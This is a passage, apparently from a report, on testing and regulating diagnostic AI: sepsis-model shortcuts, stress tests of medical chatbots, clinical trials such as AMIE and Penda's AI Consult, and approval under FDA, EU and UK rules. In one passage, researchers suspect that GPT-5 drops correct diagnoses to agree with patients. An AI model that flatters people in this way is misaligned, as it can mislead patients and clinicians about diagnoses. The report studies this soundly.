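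The first version of Epic's sepsis model contained a shortcut with worse consequences. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues report that antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. These orders predict sepsis very well in old records because doctors give antibiotics when they suspect it, so the model had partly learned to detect the doctor's suspicion. A doctor who already suspects sepsis no longer needs the alert.

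Researchers in Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays, using a clinical definition of sepsis and ignoring alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 stays with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in other outside tests. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had answered a different question by testing how well the model predicted sepsis as defined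 by hospital billing.

Both examples suggest a check in which the developer removes the evidence that ought to matter, such as the image, and sees whether the score falls as far as it should. For a warning system, the developer also removes everything that clinicians recorded after they became suspicious. Wong and colleagues did a version of this with Epic's second model by counting only predictions made before the first relevant order. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so the second model depends much less on the doctor's suspicion than the first.

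### The same case in different words

A doctor should reach the same diagnosis whether a patient is calm, upset or long-winded. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, first as tidy text and then in a more lifelike form. Some lifelike versions added irrelevant detail or emotional language, some scrambled the order of events, and in others the patient contradicted the test results. When the models had to identify the most urgent problem, five of the seven each got 39 of 40 tidy cases right.

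The models differed most clearly on cases with contradictory information. In one, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. The table shows how often each model got a case wrong after getting the tidy version right.

| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% |
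| Qwen3-8B after medical fine-tuning | 50% |

Shen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned to be agreeable from reinforcement learning on human ratings, but they did not test this. GPT-5's 27% is only nine cases, and its difference from DeepSeek is barely statistically significant. When judging urgency, the four large models each abandoned about 5% of their right answers.

The last row shows that Qwen3-8B abandoned 9 right answers before fine-tuning and 14 out of 28 afterwards. Training on tidy question-answer pairs may have made the model worse at handling contradictory or rambling patients. One model's results can't prove that medical fine-tuning does this in general, but they are a good reason for anyone fine-tuning a small model to include such patients in the training pairs.

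A model that rarely changes its answers can also be misleading. A version of Qwen compressed to run on cheaper hardware changed only 5% of its answers when the patient contradicted the tests, a smaller share than any of the large models. But it also scored far lower on extracting the relevant facts from a noisy story. Shen and colleagues compare it to a failing liver whose blood tests look normal because too few cells are left to leak enzymes. The comparison may be too harsh, since their extraction score also falls when answers are long, but a steady answer is of little use if the model has missed the relevant facts.

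The wording of the developer's instructions also affects accuracy. When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", the change in accuracy on individual diseases ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 11.

A rewording test takes little work. A clinician rewrites 100 examination cases the way real patients would describe them, without changing the facts that decide the diagnosis, and the developer counts how many of the system's answers change. The system should also answer the original cases twice, to show how many answers change without any rewording.

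### How far better models close the gap

Much of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced, and newer ones have closed some of the gaps. Epic's second sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, and its alerts were right about twice as often. Each site had adjusted the new model to its own past patients, which directly addresses distribution shift. In the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, the strongest models lost far less performance than the weakest when patients were mistaken. Gu and colleagues found that newer models still improved under the stricter tests, but only modestly.

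A better model helps most with problems of reasoning, such as handling false beliefs and contradictions or choosing tests. It helps less when the model doesn't receive the information it needs. No model can read a black photograph or take account of a symptom the patient didn't mention, although a good one will ask about symptoms. Models will also keep raising many false alarms for rare diseases unless their specificity becomes extremely high. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users, and testing the models alone cannot settle that question.

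Doctors also do worse with real patients than in exams. Sarvari and Al-fagih cite estimates that diagnostic errors cause about 10% of patient deaths, and that three quarters of these errors are errors of thinking. The most common is settling on one diagnosis too early, which resembles what the systems in ClinEdge did with images. In the study by Hager and colleagues, doctors who had all the information and only four possible diseases to consider still got 8% to 13% of the cases wrong. The first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases that met a definition of sepsis, but clinicians do not always recognise such cases in time either.

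A lower score on real cases is therefore not enough reason to reject a system. A system might score 95% in an examination and 80% on untidy real cases, while clinicians score 85% and 70%. The system has lost 15 points but still scores higher than the clinicians. If the clinicians had lost only 3 points, they would score higher than the system. Testing only the system would not show which of these is true, so clinicians have to be tested on the same real cases.

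## Trials on real patients

Comparing a system with clinicians on real cases requires a clinical study. Such studies fall into four levels of evidence, which differ greatly in what they can prove.

| Kind of study | What happens | What a good result justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system works on live cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | Showing the output to clinicians under supervision | How people react to the output |
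| Supervised feasibility study | A small group uses the system while a clinician watches | A larger trial | Whether care improves, and how often rare harms occur |
| Randomised trial of accuracy | Chance decides who gets the system, and researchers compare diagnoses | A claim that people diagnose better or faster with the system | Whether patients end up healthier |
| Randomised trial of outcomes | Chance decides who gets the system, and researchers compare patients' health | A claim of benefit for patients like those in the trial | Other patients, later versions and very rare harms |

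Silent running puts patients at almost no risk and quickly shows how many photographs a classifier rejects or how many false alarms it raises. A chatbot can't run completely silently because it has to talk to someone, but researchers can hide the riskiest part of its output.

The last two steps use random assignment because people who choose a new tool differ from those who don't. Doctors who volunteer to use it may be more careful than their colleagues, and patients who agree to chat with it may be younger and less ill. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody has measured.

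### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's chatbot AMIE had already outscored primary care physicians in text consultations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's first use with real patients, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

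Each patient had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint. Up to five days before the appointment, they answered AMIE's questions in a text chat, and AMIE ended by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the doctor.

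A physician watched every chat through screen-sharing and had to stop it in any of four situations:

- Someone seemed in immediate danger of harm.
- The chat caused the patient serious distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The team began with ten patients, then paused to review the transcripts before recruiting more. In the end, 100 patients completed a chat, and the supervisors did not stop any of the chats.

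The supervisors stepped in three times without stopping the chat: to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Without supervision, nobody would have made these interventions, two of which concerned possible emergencies. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

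Zero stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. After 50 chats AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each version therefore had only about 50 chats, so the true rate for either one could be as high as about 6%.

#### How accurate AMIE was

Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists read the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

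The reference standard was weak for about half the patients. In 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment, which AMIE's list may have influenced. Accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, but they may just have been easier. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so AMIE's influence on the doctors probably doesn't explain most of the result.

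Internists also rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans higher on practicality and cost-effectiveness. AMIE's plans had been kept hidden, so the researchers discovered this weakness before any patient went for an unnecessary test.

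This does not prove that AMIE is as good as a doctor. A study of 98 patients can easily miss a real difference, and the researchers did not test whether AMIE came within a stated margin of the doctors. The doctors could also examine the patient, look up the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with doctors who often had AMIE's help, which makes AMIE's ratings more impressive but gives little evidence of how the doctors would have done without it.

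The blinding was imperfect too. The researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one and used a language model to put all the plans into the same format. The raters still offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct (59 / 84), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding robust, which seems to overstate how well it worked.

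#### What the Boston study leaves open

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so nobody knows whether the appointments went better than they would have without it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a controlled comparison the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit. Doctors returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary, and in 33 of the other 44 they had read it and found it helpful.

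The participants were also a small and unrepresentative share of the clinic's patients. The 100 completed chats correspond to about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study. Participants had to have English as their primary language and a laptop or desktop computer, since the supervision did not work on a phone. The study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

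The study's most serious gap is that it can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, such as a heart attack in a patient who had booked an appointment for indigestion. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and none were sent for it as a result of their chats with AMIE.

Excluding patients by their stated complaint can miss some of them. Of the 114 people who started a session, two turned out to have a concern about pregnancy or mental health that differed from the reason on their booking. In routine use, a clinic would have to expect some patients from every excluded group to reach the system.

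Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but this may partly reflect their conversation with the supervising physician, who could clear up mistakes and worries before they filled in the survey. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. The patients also rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, so studies with actors probably overestimate how highly patients would rate a chatbot.

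These results justify a larger, controlled trial with a physician still watching, but not letting patients use AMIE on their own.

### Certified software that saved time but not mistakes

A randomised trial called ALLIANCE tested whether doctors diagnose better with help from Prof. Valmed, a language model sold for medical use in the European Union since its certification in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway each worked through three written cases of rare diseases, taken from published case reports, with or without Prof. Valmed. The trial involved no real patients and has the usual limitations of an examination.

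The before-and-after figures come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right leading diagnosis, before using the tools | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right leading diagnosis, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three, after | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

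Accuracy rose by half with Prof. Valmed, but it rose just as much in the control group (second column), which looked things up in the usual way. The faster diagnoses can therefore be attributed to the software, but the gain in accuracy cannot. The 10-point lead in the third row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291).

Saving almost two minutes per case could be valuable, but a written case involves only reading, searching and thinking. A real consultation also includes questions, an examination and paperwork, which this software would not necessarily shorten. Doctors who already use a general chatbot might save less time, because the control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registration on Syfrah.

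More worryingly, the doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. In the Prof. Valmed group, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, widening the gap from 17 percentage points to 24. The software alone also got 33.3% of the leading diagnoses right, the same as the doctors who used it. This could be a coincidence, but the researchers also found signs that doctors relied on it too much. Only 36% of its users said mistakes were easy to correct.

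With 82 doctors, the trial is informative about how doctors behave on these three cases, but three cases can't represent a whole specialty, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found the reverse pattern in a related trial, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. Students who used a language model were more accurate but slower. A hospital that wants either benefit should test the tool with the kind of staff who will use it.

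### Checking clinicians' work in Nairobi

Far fewer studies have measured whether patients recover better. One such study took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads what the officer types into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

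Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, prompted by the tool, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said that without the tool the child would have gone home. This case shows how the tool can help, but a trial is needed to measure how often it does.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised the clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient would still know it with the next. They switched the tool on for 52 officers and left it off for 51. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

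Research assistants who did not know the patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Physicians who could not see the patient's group decided whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure.

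#### The effect on patients

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore did not show that patients did better with the tool.

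The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across the clinics, as they were here. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, for example, that the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each of two clinics.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
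|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 84 of 2,800 (3%) |
| Both | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but looks harmful overall, because most of the patients seen with it attend the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened at Penda, where the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted result is therefore the better one to use, but it ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so it is still compatible with no benefit.

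#### The effect on errors

The tool had a clearer effect on the clinicians' records. A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 visits. When the officer had the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at Penda, in which an almost identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors.

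However, the panel judged the officers' written records, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, in malaria prescriptions or in the treatment of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

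#### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If a tool corrected the diagnosis in 5% of visits, and one correction in ten prevented a treatment failure, failures would fall by only 5 per 1,000 visits, which is also the trial's central estimate. A worthwhile reduction in errors can therefore produce almost no visible change in patients' health.

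The officers also didn't always take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28%. Better advice alone will not help patients much if clinicians are too busy or too sceptical to act on it. But 4% of the outputs were to some degree unsafe or inappropriate, so forcing officers to follow every output would also have been risky.

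The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the sample by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 3,500 patients per group before allowing for dropouts. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, it gives about 16,200, or more than 32,000 in total. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take over 100,000 patients, according to calculations the researchers commissioned. They decided not to extend the trial.

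The physicians who reviewed the serious events linked none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool. That is reassuring, but the trial could not rule out rare harm or prove a modest benefit. A network like Penda could reasonably adopt the tool to improve records and slightly lower antibiotic costs, but it could not yet promise patients a better chance of recovery.

### Google and Included Health

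A larger trial of conversational AI may fill some of the gaps that the Boston study left. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google would work with Included Health, a US telemedicine provider. They planned to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice, but the study still needed ethics approval then. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) described the plan again in July, and no results seem to have appeared since.

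The announcement does not give the number of patients or the main outcome, and both will determine what the trial can prove. If the trial measures only whether the AI's diagnoses match the clinicians', the AI's effect on health will remain unknown. The trial should at least include a wider range of patients than one Boston clinic did, and its control group will let the researchers measure what the AI adds.

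Other randomised studies are appearing quickly. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to one of five experimental AI agents that interview users about their symptoms. The study is large enough to help choose between ways of conducting the interview.

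### How to read a clinical trial of diagnostic AI

A trial's results cover only some of the patients who came to the clinic, so readers need to know who was excluded. Penda's researchers screened 17,626 patients and enrolled about 55% of them, compared with 7% in Boston. They excluded planned visits, such as vaccinations, and patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. A hospital can apply a trial's entry rules to last month's appointments and count how many of its patients would have qualified. If those who would not have qualified include the patients a wrong answer could hurt most, the hospital needs separate evidence before using the system with them.

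**What was the system compared with?** A trial that compares five AI agents only with each other can identify the best one without showing that it is better than an ordinary visit. The benefit a trial finds also depends on how good ordinary care already is. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which probably left less for the tool to correct than at a clinic without such checks. A hospital should look for trials whose control group received care similar to what its own patients get now, including any AI its doctors already use.

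**Was the outcome accuracy or health?** Measuring accuracy can be enough when earlier research has shown that treating the people a test identifies will help them. Finding diabetic eye disease in time can save a patient's sight, so an accurate screening program is likely to help if patients can get treatment. Accuracy is a poor substitute for health outcomes when most patients would recover anyway or when the new diagnosis would not change their treatment. A trial that measures health avoids this problem, but readers still have to check the smallest benefit it could detect and how long it followed the patients. Fourteen days of follow-up can show whether a fever clears but is too short to show whether a missed cancer spreads.

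## Who approves a system, and what the approval covers

Someone must decide that the trial results are good enough for a particular purpose and sign for that decision. Up to three parties do this in turn.

| Who signs | Usual evidence | What the signature covers | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's clinicians | The company's own tests | Release for the purpose the company has chosen | Independent checking |
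| A regulator, or a body that acts for it | A file from the developer, sometimes with a clinical trial | Sale of the product for a stated intended use | Whether it suits a particular hospital, and often whether patients get healthier |
| The hospital | The regulator's documents, the seller's answers and a local test | Use by certain staff on certain patients | The decision about each patient |

The intended use specifies the task, the patients and the users. A system approved to detect eye disease in adults with diabetes is not approved for use in children or for finding glaucoma in the same photographs.

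### The developer's own clinicians

The company that makes a system signs it off first, and some products need no other sign-off before a hospital can buy them. One is TORTUS, a British program that listens to consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published the company's account of the product in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). TORTUS AI self-certified the product as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. No outside body oversees how the company monitors it after release.

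Class I is defensible for a program that only writes notes, especially as clinicians must review each note before it enters the record. But a language model can add a conclusion that nobody stated, and the program then influences the diagnosis without approval to do so. TORTUS AI calls this "scope drift" and tested a filter against it. The filter cut the share of affected passages from 2.2% to 0.3% in artificial consultations, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. At the latter rate, if a note had 20 passages and errors occurred independently, about 23% of notes would still contain at least one error, so the clinician's review remains essential.

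TORTUS AI ran these tests itself, and it deserves credit for publishing the less flattering figures from real consultations. But the same company defined the product's purpose, chose the tests, judged the results and earns money if the product passes. Requiring licensed clinicians to approve a release adds medical knowledge, but the conflict of interest remains if the company pays them, as Doctronic paid the physicians who reviewed its renewals in Utah.

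A company can reduce the conflict of interest by giving its clinicians the power to stop a release and by keeping their pay independent of the launch date. It can also have an outsider hold the results until they are final, as IDx did for its eye-screening trial. A buyer should ask whether the clinicians have ever refused a release and, if so, what happened next.

### Three routes to FDA authorisation

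Software that diagnoses disease is usually a medical device under US law, and most developers must get the FDA's permission to sell it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices on the agency's list up to 2023 and counts how many received permission by each route.

| Route | What the developer must show | Devices |
|---|---|---|
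| 510(k) clearance | The product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 668 |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low to moderate risk is safe and effective | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence shows that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 3 |

The 510(k) route suits small variations on a proven product, because repeating a large trial for each one would waste money and patients' time. But the comparison product may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

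IDx-DR took the De Novo route because no earlier device made the diagnosis without a doctor. A successful De Novo application creates a category that later products can cite in their own 510(k) applications. One good trial can therefore allow later products to reach the market with much less evidence.

### Diagnostic tools that need no FDA review

In 2016, Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explained how it interprets the exclusion in new guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29 as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding. A tool escapes regulation as a device if it meets all four conditions:

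- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, laboratory results, written reports and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

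Under the previous guidance, from 2022, a tool had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

| No FDA review expected | Still a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or just one if the alternatives are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |
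| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan to produce those findings |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury |

Image classifiers therefore remain devices even if they offer only a ranked list. Sepsis alarms and any tool that advises patients directly also remain devices, so a chatbot like AMIE, which suggests possible diagnoses to the patient, would not qualify for the exclusion.

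The case for the change is that the old rule made some tools worse. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the criticism that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to one option. A doctor who reads a diagnosis padded with four unlikely alternatives may order tests to rule them out. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, also argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

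In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take histories are likely to reach clinics without FDA vetting, including some that would probably have needed it before. Some systems work on their own and refer only difficult cases to a doctor, but AI is bad at recognising when it needs help, and companies may have little incentive to build more cautious systems if no regulator requires them. They also see a risk in the hand-off to the doctor, who may miss the decisive symptom if given too little information or too much, and too much may also prompt needless tests. Making the software's reasoning visible does not settle how much information a busy doctor should see.

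The exclusion depends heavily on the clinician's ability to check the software. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to do this, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. The FDA keeps tools for urgent decisions under regulation partly because of automation bias. But the bias also occurs outside emergencies, and the ALLIANCE trial found signs of it in doctors who used Prof. Valmed on written cases.

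A system is allowed to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but before release only the developer judges whether they are. A system that settles on one disease too early will also give a single diagnosis, because it has failed to consider the others.

A strict reading of the fourth condition could still exclude many language models. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device because clinicians cannot see which variables influenced a recommendation or how the cases were distributed. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but its developer usually cannot show that the explanation matches what produced the answer. None of the FDA's examples involves a chatbot, so developers have to guess how strictly the agency will apply the condition to one.

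The critics are right about the risk, but losing FDA review removes less protection than it may seem to, because a 510(k) review often requires no clinical trial. The loss of duties after release may matter more. Makers of regulated devices must report serious problems to the FDA, while a hospital using an excluded tool may have to discover them itself. For tools that doctors use without time pressure, the new boundary is reasonable only if hospitals do the testing that the FDA no longer asks for.

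The boundary may move again. The FDA's August discussion paper would rank generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, supports that approach. The agency has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*.

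### The trials behind 1,357 authorised devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for public trial evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
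| Tested for patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include death, serious illness, daily functioning and quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main result, and three measured effects on work processes. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Twenty-five had 500 participants or fewer, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. Radiology had 1,059 authorised devices and three registered trials.

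These counts are minimums. The researchers followed registry links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, some of which were inaccessible, so they could have missed trials of devices authorized by another route. They also left out unregistered studies and tests that companies keep private. Devices other than the three may therefore have outcome evidence. The researchers did not count trials for devices without AI, which might look little better.

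*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found study details for only 368 of the 691 devices it reviewed, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. Just 31 devices came with information on patients' demographics, without which a hospital cannot tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

The other 1,354 devices may still be useful without outcome trials, because accuracy can be enough when a disease has a proven treatment. The lack of trials matters more for a tool that changes what doctors do in less predictable ways, such as prompting extra tests.

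Abulibdeh and colleagues propose prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. A minimum of 2,000 is too low for much of primary care. The trial at Penda's clinics in Nairobi needed about 7,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of treatment failures. Regulators should base the required trial size on the expected benefit.

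### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no central agency that authorises medical software as the FDA does. Under its Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis usually falls into Class IIa or higher. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the developer's quality system, technical file and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate for the software's intended purpose.

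Prof. Valmed has EU certification, but a similar text-based tool for American doctors might need no FDA review. The certificate did not establish that doctors diagnose better with the tool, and the ALLIANCE trial later found no such improvement. A hospital therefore has to ask the same questions about benefit whether a product has a certificate or an exemption.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and its high-risk rules cover matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A political agreement in May 2026 settled that AI devices fall under both sets of rules, although some companies had hoped that only the device rules would apply, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

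These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. The duties for AI in regulated products will now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission can also stop parts of the Act from applying where device law already has similar requirements, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, so developers do not yet know every duty that will start on that date.

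A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would change the device rules too, relaxing the classification of some devices and ending the fixed five-year cycle of recertification, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, but it is not yet law. Without a fixed renewal date, hospitals and regulators would depend more on monitoring to notice that a certified system had become less accurate.

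In Britain, companies can certify Class I devices themselves, while approved bodies check those in higher classes. The existing rules fit language models poorly, so the MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test unclear rules on real products. Its second phase had seven participants. TORTUS AI and the online healthcare provider Numan examined when a product outgrows its approved purpose. Two makers of pathology software studied how to measure performance. The other three participants tested ways to monitor a system and plan its updates, using NHS England's tool for summarising records, Eye2Gene and DeepX AI.

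Taking part in the AI Airlock does not count as approval of a product. The companies carried out the tests and wrote the case studies, while the MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods. A hospital that sees "AI Airlock" in a sales brochure should still ask what class the product is in and who certified it.

### The hospital's review

A regulator cannot know whether a hospital's cameras, patients and staff resemble those in the developer's tests. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives doctors a way to check this without specialist knowledge of AI. Its five parts are applied here to an imaginary classifier for skin lesions.

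| Part of the review | What the hospital asks | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Does it work on the scalp, hands and mucous membranes? Is it for dermatologists or family doctors? | The seller describes it as "for clinicians" |
| Training and test data | Did biopsies or expert opinion supply the answers? How many separate patients were there? | The seller calls it "validated" without explaining how |
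| Risks | When does it fail, and who must check its output? | The seller claims "no notable biases" but has no results by subgroup |
| Performance | What are its sensitivity and specificity in clinics like ours? | The seller offers one accuracy figure from old records |
| Workflow and monitoring | Who watches for declining performance, and who approves updates? | Nobody has responsibility for either |

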